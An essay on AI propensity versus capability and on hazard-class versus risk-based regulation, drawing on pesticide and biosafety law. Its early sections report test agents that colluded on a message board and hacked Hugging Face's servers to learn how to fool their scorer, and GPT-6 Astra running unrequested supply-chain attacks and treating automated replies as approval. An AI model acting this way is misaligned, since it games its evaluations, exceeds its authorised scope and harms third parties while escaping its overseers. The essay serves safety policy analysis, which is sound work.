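A capability is what a model would reliably do if it tried, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose, which includes how often it tries. The two combine roughly like this:

chance of unrequested harm = chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose two agents would each succeed in 80 per cent of attempts to break into a neighbouring computer (the numbers are invented). During ordinary office work, one makes such an attempt without being told to in 1 task out of 1,000, and the other in 1 out of 10. The first therefore breaks in during 0.08 per cent of its tasks and the second during 8 per cent. Both score 80 per cent on a capability test in which they are instructed to break in. That score is the right figure for assessing the risk from a malicious user, who would order the attack, but it is little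 help to a company choosing an agent to sort its invoices, because it doesn't measure how often each agent attempts a break-in unprompted.

A worn brake counts as a malfunction because it no longer does what its designer specified. An AI agent that breaks into a computer may have no faulty part, and it is less clear what specification it has violated. Its instructions state some of its developer's intentions, but training may have rewarded behaviour that matches neither the instructions nor the intentions.

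### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

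The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents four days later.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had already worked out what to submit, but expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. Early reports had suggested that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

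Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most showed both. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Their analysis also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making errors.

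Attacking Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

### A failure or a capability at work

Several protections failed or were missing. The isolation depended on a shared service with unknown flaws, and OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant that activity was.

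Unlike a brake that breaks down, however, the agents were using the kind of skill the test was meant to measure. They found flaws and combined them, but against a target that nobody had given them, Hugging Face. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. One of these continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few declined to take part. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

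The attack therefore involved both a failure of the safeguards and a dangerous capability, which need to be addressed differently. Better isolation might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they would still have tried to cheat. Less capable agents with the same propensity might have tried just as often and failed. OpenAI attributes part of the propensity to a training run that contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during that run, and training then reinforced them. If so, the agents were doing something they had learned, and "malfunction" describes the safeguards better than it describes the model.

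### Two tests that rank the same models differently

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used a simulation to test whether an early version would go beyond its assignment. AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Astra completed an unrequested attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 completed none, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

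A completed attack requires both propensity and capability, so these percentages don't measure propensity alone. Suppose Sol completed a quarter of the attacks it attempted and Astra completed 80 per cent (again invented). Then

- Sol would have attempted an attack in 6.3 / 0.25, or about 25 per cent of runs
- Astra would have attempted one in 29.2 / 0.8, or about 37 per cent of runs

Astra's completion rate is 4.6 times Sol's, but in this example it attempts attacks only about 1.4 times as often. The real difference in attempts is probably larger, since AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activities. The gap in capability is real, and it also appeared in a harder exercise that AISI reported in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the exercise, in which AISI told the models to take control of a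 simulated company network. Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. The exercise did not measure propensity, because the models were following AISI's instructions.

Unlike the older models, Astra often asked permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A single propensity score would not show this difference between a model that seldom attacks but never asks permission and one that often does both.

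OpenAI's own results rank the two models in the opposite order. The software security company Socket quotes OpenAI's figures alongside AISI's findings in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Model | Completed an unrequested attack (AISI) | Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |

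Both results can be correct, because the tests measured different behaviour in different settings. OpenAI may have trained Astra against the kind of overreach its own test measures, without fixing the kind that AISI found. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI's main reservation about its own result was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

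### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

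The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. The Hugging Face attack was a more extreme case of this problem, since the agents kept going on tasks they could not solve.

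OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have led to this decision, because they determine which safeguards a model needs, and the stated objection was to how the model behaved. A manufacturer might withdraw a chemical because customers kept misusing it, but a chemical cannot be given instructions, so it cannot be withdrawn for failing to follow them.

### Pathogens and the search for a way out

Pathogens are a closer comparison to AI agents than poisons are, because they copy themselves, spread and evolve. A strain of bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic when chance mutations help some of the bacteria survive and leave more descendants. Unlike a bacterium, an agent can respond to an obstacle by looking for another route within the same task, while its weights stay the same.

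Some of what happened on the message board resembled an infection. When the board became too crowded, one agent set up a personal mailbox, and others copied the idea. But an agent could read another's message, judge whether the idea was useful and change it before passing it on, which a virus cannot do.

This difference matters for containment. Suppose a laboratory and an AI test environment each have 20 places where something could escape, and each place has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden gap. An accident that exposes one place at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding a gap. An agent that tries all 20 finds at least one with probability

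1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent, if the gaps are independent. A biosafety engineer can plan mostly for accidents and careless staff, while the engineer of an AI test environment has to assume that something inside may search for the weakest point. Malicious staff can of course search for weak points in a laboratory too, but the pathogen does not help them.

### Manheim's objection to biological comparisons

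David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between the two fields outweigh the similarities. He compares them in three respects:

- Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy and politics, few of which anyone built to withstand such attacks.
- Public health has large budgets, tested ways of limiting pandemics and an international ban on biological weapons. Measures against AI risks are mostly theoretical.
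- Laboratories have established standards and known bodies to report to. AI had no equivalent when he wrote.

The last point is out of date because EU law now requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The first point has held up better, since the Hugging Face agents used flaws in ordinary software, which has no defense comparable to an immune system.

One reader objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim replied that these hosts are also fairly static and well adapted. Another reader doubted that immunology is well understood, because an immunologist who was asked whether a new vaccine would cause an autoimmune reaction would recommend tests and trials. Manheim accepted the uncertainty but answered that immunologists at least have agreed methods for finding out, even if they are expensive, whereas nobody can verify that an AI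 system is safe without deploying it. AISI found dangerous behaviour in simulations before release, which weakens that claim a little. But AISI could not be sure that Astra would behave the same way outside a simulation, which supports Manheim's claim.

A commenter named Steve argued against weighing all the similarities between AI and pathogens against all the differences, because an analogy can only be judged on a particular point. He and Manheim, for example, have similar anatomy but probably quite different taste in films, so asking whether they are alike overall is meaningless. Manheim agreed in principle but replied that people do not use the comparison so carefully. He accepts the specific claim that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially, but he objects to general claims, such as that AI needs to be regulated the way pathogens are.

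Steve has the better account of analogies, and Manheim's complaint is mostly about how people use them. By Steve's test, AI safety can borrow biosafety's practice of assessing the agent and the work separately, but not its assumption that the agent will not plan an escape. Manheim's three headings do not include this assumption. Another reader came close to identifying it by claiming that a misaligned superintelligence would always take the shortest path to any task. The July agents do not fit that description well, since they spent days on an attack that could not have raised their scores.

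### Whether propensity could be one more hazard class

A regulator might respond by giving each model a propensity grade beside its capability grades. The EU's code already lists propensities as a separate source of risk. Propensity passes the duplicate test because exact copies of a model would behave alike on average in the same setting. But a grade would be useful only if propensity also stayed reasonably stable across settings, or if models at least kept the same ranking, and the evidence so far suggests that neither is true.

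| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Scaffold and standing instructions | With those of ChatGPT, the propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
| Difficulty of the task | Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved were far more likely to come up on the message board |
| Behaviour of other agents | Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent after one showed a way into Hugging Face |
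| Stated limits | After AISI spelled out what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside it |
| Choice of test | Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test and better in OpenAI's |

The effect of difficulty is large. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from that group was therefore

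(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Unsolved tasks may have drawn more discussion partly because agents spent longer on them, but that is also a condition that a tester would have to fix.

A 100-fold change would make a toxicity class meaningless. It would raise the powder's LD50 from 40 to 4,000 mg/kg and move it from Category 2 to Category 5. The 100-fold figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, and the company has reason to show that its product is safer than its test environment. Still, instructions and supervision plausibly matter this much, and if they do, a propensity grade would describe the assembled system more than the weights.

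Instructions may also have contributed to other incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that in late July, agents in a test with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Simon Willison, a programmer, notes that most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, while OpenAI reports two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may therefore differ on the same task, but nobody had told these agents how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. In October, AISI published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Anthropic explains that in its own incidents, it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that attacks what it has been told is a practice target may be less likely to attack a real hospital.

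The GHS has a class for self-reactive substances, which can decompose violently without a spark or even air. Testers measure the lowest temperature at which the reaction runs away, and they specify the package size because larger packages lose heat more slowly. The result of a test of an AI agent's propensity to cause harm would likewise apply only under the conditions tested, including the agent's instructions and permissions. Setting those conditions would be harder than for chemicals. Temperature is a single quantity, and raising it makes the reaction more likely, but an extra instruction could make an agent more careful or give it an excuse to cause harm.

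The result would also have to include the number of agents. Suppose an agent seeks unauthorised help from other agents in 1 task out of 10,000. There would be a 74 per cent chance that a test of 3,000 separate runs would produce no such case (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If the company then launched 30,000 agents on one task each, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would seek such help. The board that drew in 1,200 agents in July began when one agent asked for help on an impossible task.

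## Whether a hazard class alone should decide what is allowed

Even a perfectly reliable hazard grade for an AI system would not settle what to do about the system. Under the GHS, a chemical's hazard class leads only to a label and a safety data sheet. Legislators can also require precautions or ban the chemical based on its class. They have argued for decades about when the class alone justifies a ban and when officials should estimate the risk first.

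### Pesticides that a hazard class keeps off the market

European Union pesticide law has some of the strictest rules that restrict products by hazard class. A company that wants to sell a weedkiller must first get approval for its active substance, the ingredient that kills the weeds. Under Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009, officials must normally refuse approval if the substance falls into certain hazard classes, without estimating how many people its use would harm.

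| Hazard class, in Category 1A or 1B | Exception for low exposure |
|---|---|
| Causes mutations that can be inherited | None |
| Causes cancer | Only if human exposure is negligible |
| Harms fertility or unborn children | Only if human exposure is negligible |

Exposure counts as negligible only if farmers use the substance in a closed system, or in other conditions that exclude contact with people, and residues in food stay within a very low default limit. Gloves and a mask reduce contact but do not exclude it, so on a plain reading they are not enough. Officials can also approve some barred substances for up to five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plant health, but mutagens and known human carcinogens never qualify for this approval.

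The powder from the locked store would not be barred in this way, although it is labelled "Fatal if swallowed". Officials would estimate how much of it farm workers, neighbours and consumers would take in, and could approve it if the amounts were low enough. It is treated differently partly because acute poisoning usually shows within days and only above a certain dose, whereas a cancer may appear decades after exposure, and for some carcinogens scientists cannot identify a safe dose.

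### Glyphosate and the cancer agency

In March 2015 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

IARC assesses whether something can cause cancer at all, not how many cancers it causes at the doses people encounter. EFSA also had to consider doses, and it set an acceptable daily intake for glyphosate of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a person weighing 60 kilograms could take in 30 milligrams every day for life. In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's food agency looked only at diet and found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. That finding is compatible with IARC's, because something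 that can cause cancer may still be harmless in the amounts people eat.

The difference between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute, though, since EFSA disagreed about the hazard too. IARC considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, and relied on publicly available studies. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently.

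The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee, which does not consider exposure when it classifies substances, decided in 2017 and 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. A Category 1B classification would have triggered the bar on approval. Without it, the European Commission could take exposure into account, and in November 2023 it renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years.

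IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, though many people read them as a ranking of danger. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because IARC is convinced that both cause cancer. When it classified processed meat in 2015, IARC cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in it, compared with about a million from tobacco. The EU's carcinogen categories also mainly express how strong the evidence is. A ban that starts at Category 1B therefore depends more on how sure regulators are than on how many people would fall ill.

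### The case for acting on the class

Exposure is hard to predict. Officials who approve a pesticide on condition that farmers wear protective clothing have to guess how many will wear it in hot weather. Defenders of risk assessment reply that officials can make pessimistic assumptions and assume, for example, that a third of farmers will ignore the instructions. But this only helps with mistakes and uses that officials can foresee.

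A class is also simple to apply. Once a committee has assigned it, a small agency can enforce the rule without building its own model of exposure. However, because so much depends on the classification, much of the argument shifts to it. Manufacturers of titanium dioxide, for example, contested its classification in two courts.

Defenders of hazard triggers also want the producer to carry the burden of proof. Under the pesticide rule, a company that wants an exception must show that exposure is negligible, and the public does not have to show that anyone has fallen ill. Risk-based rules can do this too, though, since pesticide companies have to supply safety data even for substances that no hazard class bars.

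### Potency, benefits and controls

The main complaint against hazard triggers is that they ignore potency. Suppose weedkiller A is an established carcinogen that would cause one extra cancer per million users. Weedkiller B is only a suspected carcinogen. There is a 20 per cent chance that it causes cancer at all, but if it does, it would cause 1,000 cases per million users (the figures are invented). The expected number of cancers from B is

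0.2 × 1,000 = 200 per million users

The class bars A and leaves B eligible, although B is 200 times worse on average. B would still have to pass a risk assessment, which might stop it, but a strict cut-off gives officials no way to allow A.

Critics also object that a ban ignores a substance's benefits and what people will use instead. Many manufacturers of till receipts replaced bisphenol A, a chemical that interferes with hormones, with bisphenol S, which turned out to have similar effects. Defenders answer that bans push companies to look for safer products, and that exceptions such as the five-year approval can cover urgent needs. Both points are reasonable, but the search for safer products only works if someone tests the replacement as thoroughly as the original.

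Finally, a hazard trigger may discount controls that work. A factory that handles a carcinogen in sealed pipes may expose nobody. EU pesticide law partly meets this objection by giving credit for closed systems, but it gives much less credit for controls that depend on how people behave.

### Risk thresholds for AI

AI companies' capability thresholds are less strict than the pesticide rule. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to release a model that had crossed a threshold, once the required safeguards were in place.

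In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that capability is only a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what people care about. Other industries set limits on these directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must reduce risks that fall between two such limits until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

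A risk limit of this kind would let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, because it could express the harm from both in deaths or money. Capability thresholds for the two areas may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Fixing the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

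Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk limit to work out where a capability threshold should be. A company would choose the limit, trace the ways in which a model could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A simplified calculation might use

extra attacks per year = groups that try × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success

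Suppose the limit is one extra attack in 10,000 years, ten groups try each year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards (again invented). The model may then add at most

0.0001 / (10 × 0.01) = 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points to a group's chance of success. The capability threshold would be the test result at which experts expect that much uplift.

But nobody knows the inputs. If the number of groups and the chance of getting past the safeguards could each be ten times higher or lower, the permitted uplift could be anywhere from 0.001 to 10 percentage points. Aviation engineers can estimate tiny risks by combining failure rates for parts they have tested many times, but no such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks. A company under commercial pressure could also lower its risk estimate by assuming fewer attackers, which is easier than changing a test result.

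For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies still base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk limits to help set them. Companies would still have to guess, but they would do so before they have a finished model they want to sell. They would need to revise the thresholds if the number of attackers or the quality of the safeguards changed.

### The Oxford proposal for risk tiers

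At a meeting a year later, experts from government, industry, universities and civil society went further, proposing to sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and to specify precautions for each tier in advance (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Tiers*). A system might be in an acceptable tier if it had an 85 per cent chance of causing fairly insignificant harm or a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and in an unacceptable tier if those chances were 95 and 5 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not proposed limits.

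The Oxford group would have companies use numerical estimates of harm wherever possible, and scenarios where the estimates are too uncertain. The top tier would be for a scenario that could happen in full, and lower tiers for scenarios that could happen in part. Companies would use capability tiers only where scenarios do not work either. This almost reverses the order of preference of Koessler and colleagues, who gave capability thresholds the main role. Schuett is an author of both proposals.

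Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising area for numerical tiers, because people already report attacks and the first ones with AI will probably be minor. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits that expectation, since the AI agents obtained only a limited amount of private data. But records of past attacks are a good guide only to similar attacks. A risk model built around criminals would have missed this one, because the attackers were agents in a company's own test.

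The Oxford group also wants companies to assess a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. It wants government institutes to supply information on who might attack and how. This information would answer part of the objection about guesswork, since an intelligence agency probably knows more about terrorist groups than an AI company does.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials ended. The company took precautions anyway, but uncertainty about the risk made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

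Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for later levels on its own. One requirement was protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic kept capability thresholds but changed what follows from them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, uses AI Safety Levels only for precautions that already protect existing models. For future models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model can help people with basic training make a known biological weapon, the developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer may support this claim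 about risk with any controls that work.

The thresholds themselves now depend partly on circumstances, and Anthropic calls them "capability or usage" thresholds.

| Threshold | What it depends on besides the model |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The user's training |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Which expertise is scarce |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | How much people rely on the system and what it can access |
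| Automated research | The cost of human researchers, or the overall pace of AI progress |

The same model could reach the sabotage threshold at an AI company that lets it help train its successors, but not at a shop that uses it to answer customers. A company reaches the automated research threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic clarified in July that the second condition is not met if progress stays level only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Two companies with identical models could therefore fall on different sides of this threshold because one had run short of computing power.

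Anthropic no longer promises to follow the strictest column of its own table, which contains recommendations for the whole industry. A separate column lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. Anthropic commits to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold mainly when it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet show that the risk is contained, or when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and it does not match them. It may still pause at other times. Under these commitments, whether a model goes ahead depends on other companies as well as on the model's hazards.

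### How the risk reports work

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it is supposed to explain how its models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together. For each threat, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its precautions and state whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk. This is much closer to how a pesticide regulator assesses a substance that no hazard class bars.

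The company may argue that its models add little to the danger because other developers' models already exist. If it relies on this argument while the risk across the industry is high, it has to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the decision.

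An outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request one. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

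### OpenAI and safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Safety-critical industries such as rail and nuclear power have used safety cases for years. A regulator can use a hazard class to decide that a safety case is needed, but the case has to cover the controls and the conditions of use.

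On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful results. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

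The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors its behavior. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report (卜), describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the people responsible for the training have to answer. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time, training stops automatically.

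Most of this applies whatever the model's grade, so a model that scored below every capability threshold would still need a safety case if it was in a frontier training run. This makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, because the agents did their damage during a test, before OpenAI could have decided whether to release the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers.

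The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the plan but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the plan's reliance on lists of known risks, and wants a model's attempts to count as incidents even if safeguards stop them. Counting blocked attempts seems right, because good containment would otherwise hide a model's growing tendency to make them.

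On 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It continues to test its containment by having its strongest models try to escape.

OpenAI still supports "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in the United States, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Capability triggers can be combined with safety cases if the law uses a capability test to decide who has to make a safety case and an independent body decides whether the case is good enough.

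### How far this resembles the WHO's change

The WHO stopped tying each pathogen to a fixed containment level because the danger depends heavily on the procedure. Anthropic's sabotage threshold and its preference for arguments over fixed lists of precautions reflect similar reasoning. But the WHO was also responding to laboratories that bought more containment than they needed, whereas Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy are not evidence that the precautions were excessive. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed some thresholds, and it expected the precautions for higher levels to be out of reach.

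The WHO also had decades of experience with laboratory infections, whereas AI companies have had only a few serious incidents to learn from. Under NIH's draft policy, a laboratory that wants weaker precautions for a dangerous pathogen would usually need outside permission. An AI regulator could do the same by setting default precautions for each capability grade and letting a developer lower them only after an outside body had accepted its safety case. That would keep some of the flexibility of the WHO's approach without leaving the decision to the company selling the product.

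### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for a hazard trigger is much stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Safeguards can count for little in a risk assessment of such a release, and the developer cannot know who will use the model, so the assessment has to rest mainly on the model's capabilities.

Mistakes also last longer when a model's weights are public than when a company hosts it. Suppose a release leads to an average of one extra attack every two years. If a company hosts the model and withdraws it after a month, the average is about 0.04 extra attacks. If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for five years, the average is 2.5, or 60 times as many. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, and publishing dangerous weights would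 make an otherwise correctable mistake irremediable.

Critics of hazard triggers can fairly object that open models have benefits. Researchers can study them, and small companies can adapt them without depending on a large one. A rule that barred every model with some knowledge of biology would remove these benefits and add little safety. The trigger should therefore apply only to capabilities that could cause severe harm, and developers should be able to rebut it with evidence that the model lacks the capability and that restoring it would be hard.

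The pesticide law's five-year exception would not work for published model weights, because ending the approval would not remove the copies people had already made. A developer could instead give outside researchers access to a hosted version first, and publish the weights later if testing and experience supported it.

A company loses control of a model's weights if they are stolen, just as it does if it publishes them, so the model's grade without safeguards should also determine how well the company protects the weights. A strong filter on the hosted product may justify wider access for customers, but not weaker protection against theft.
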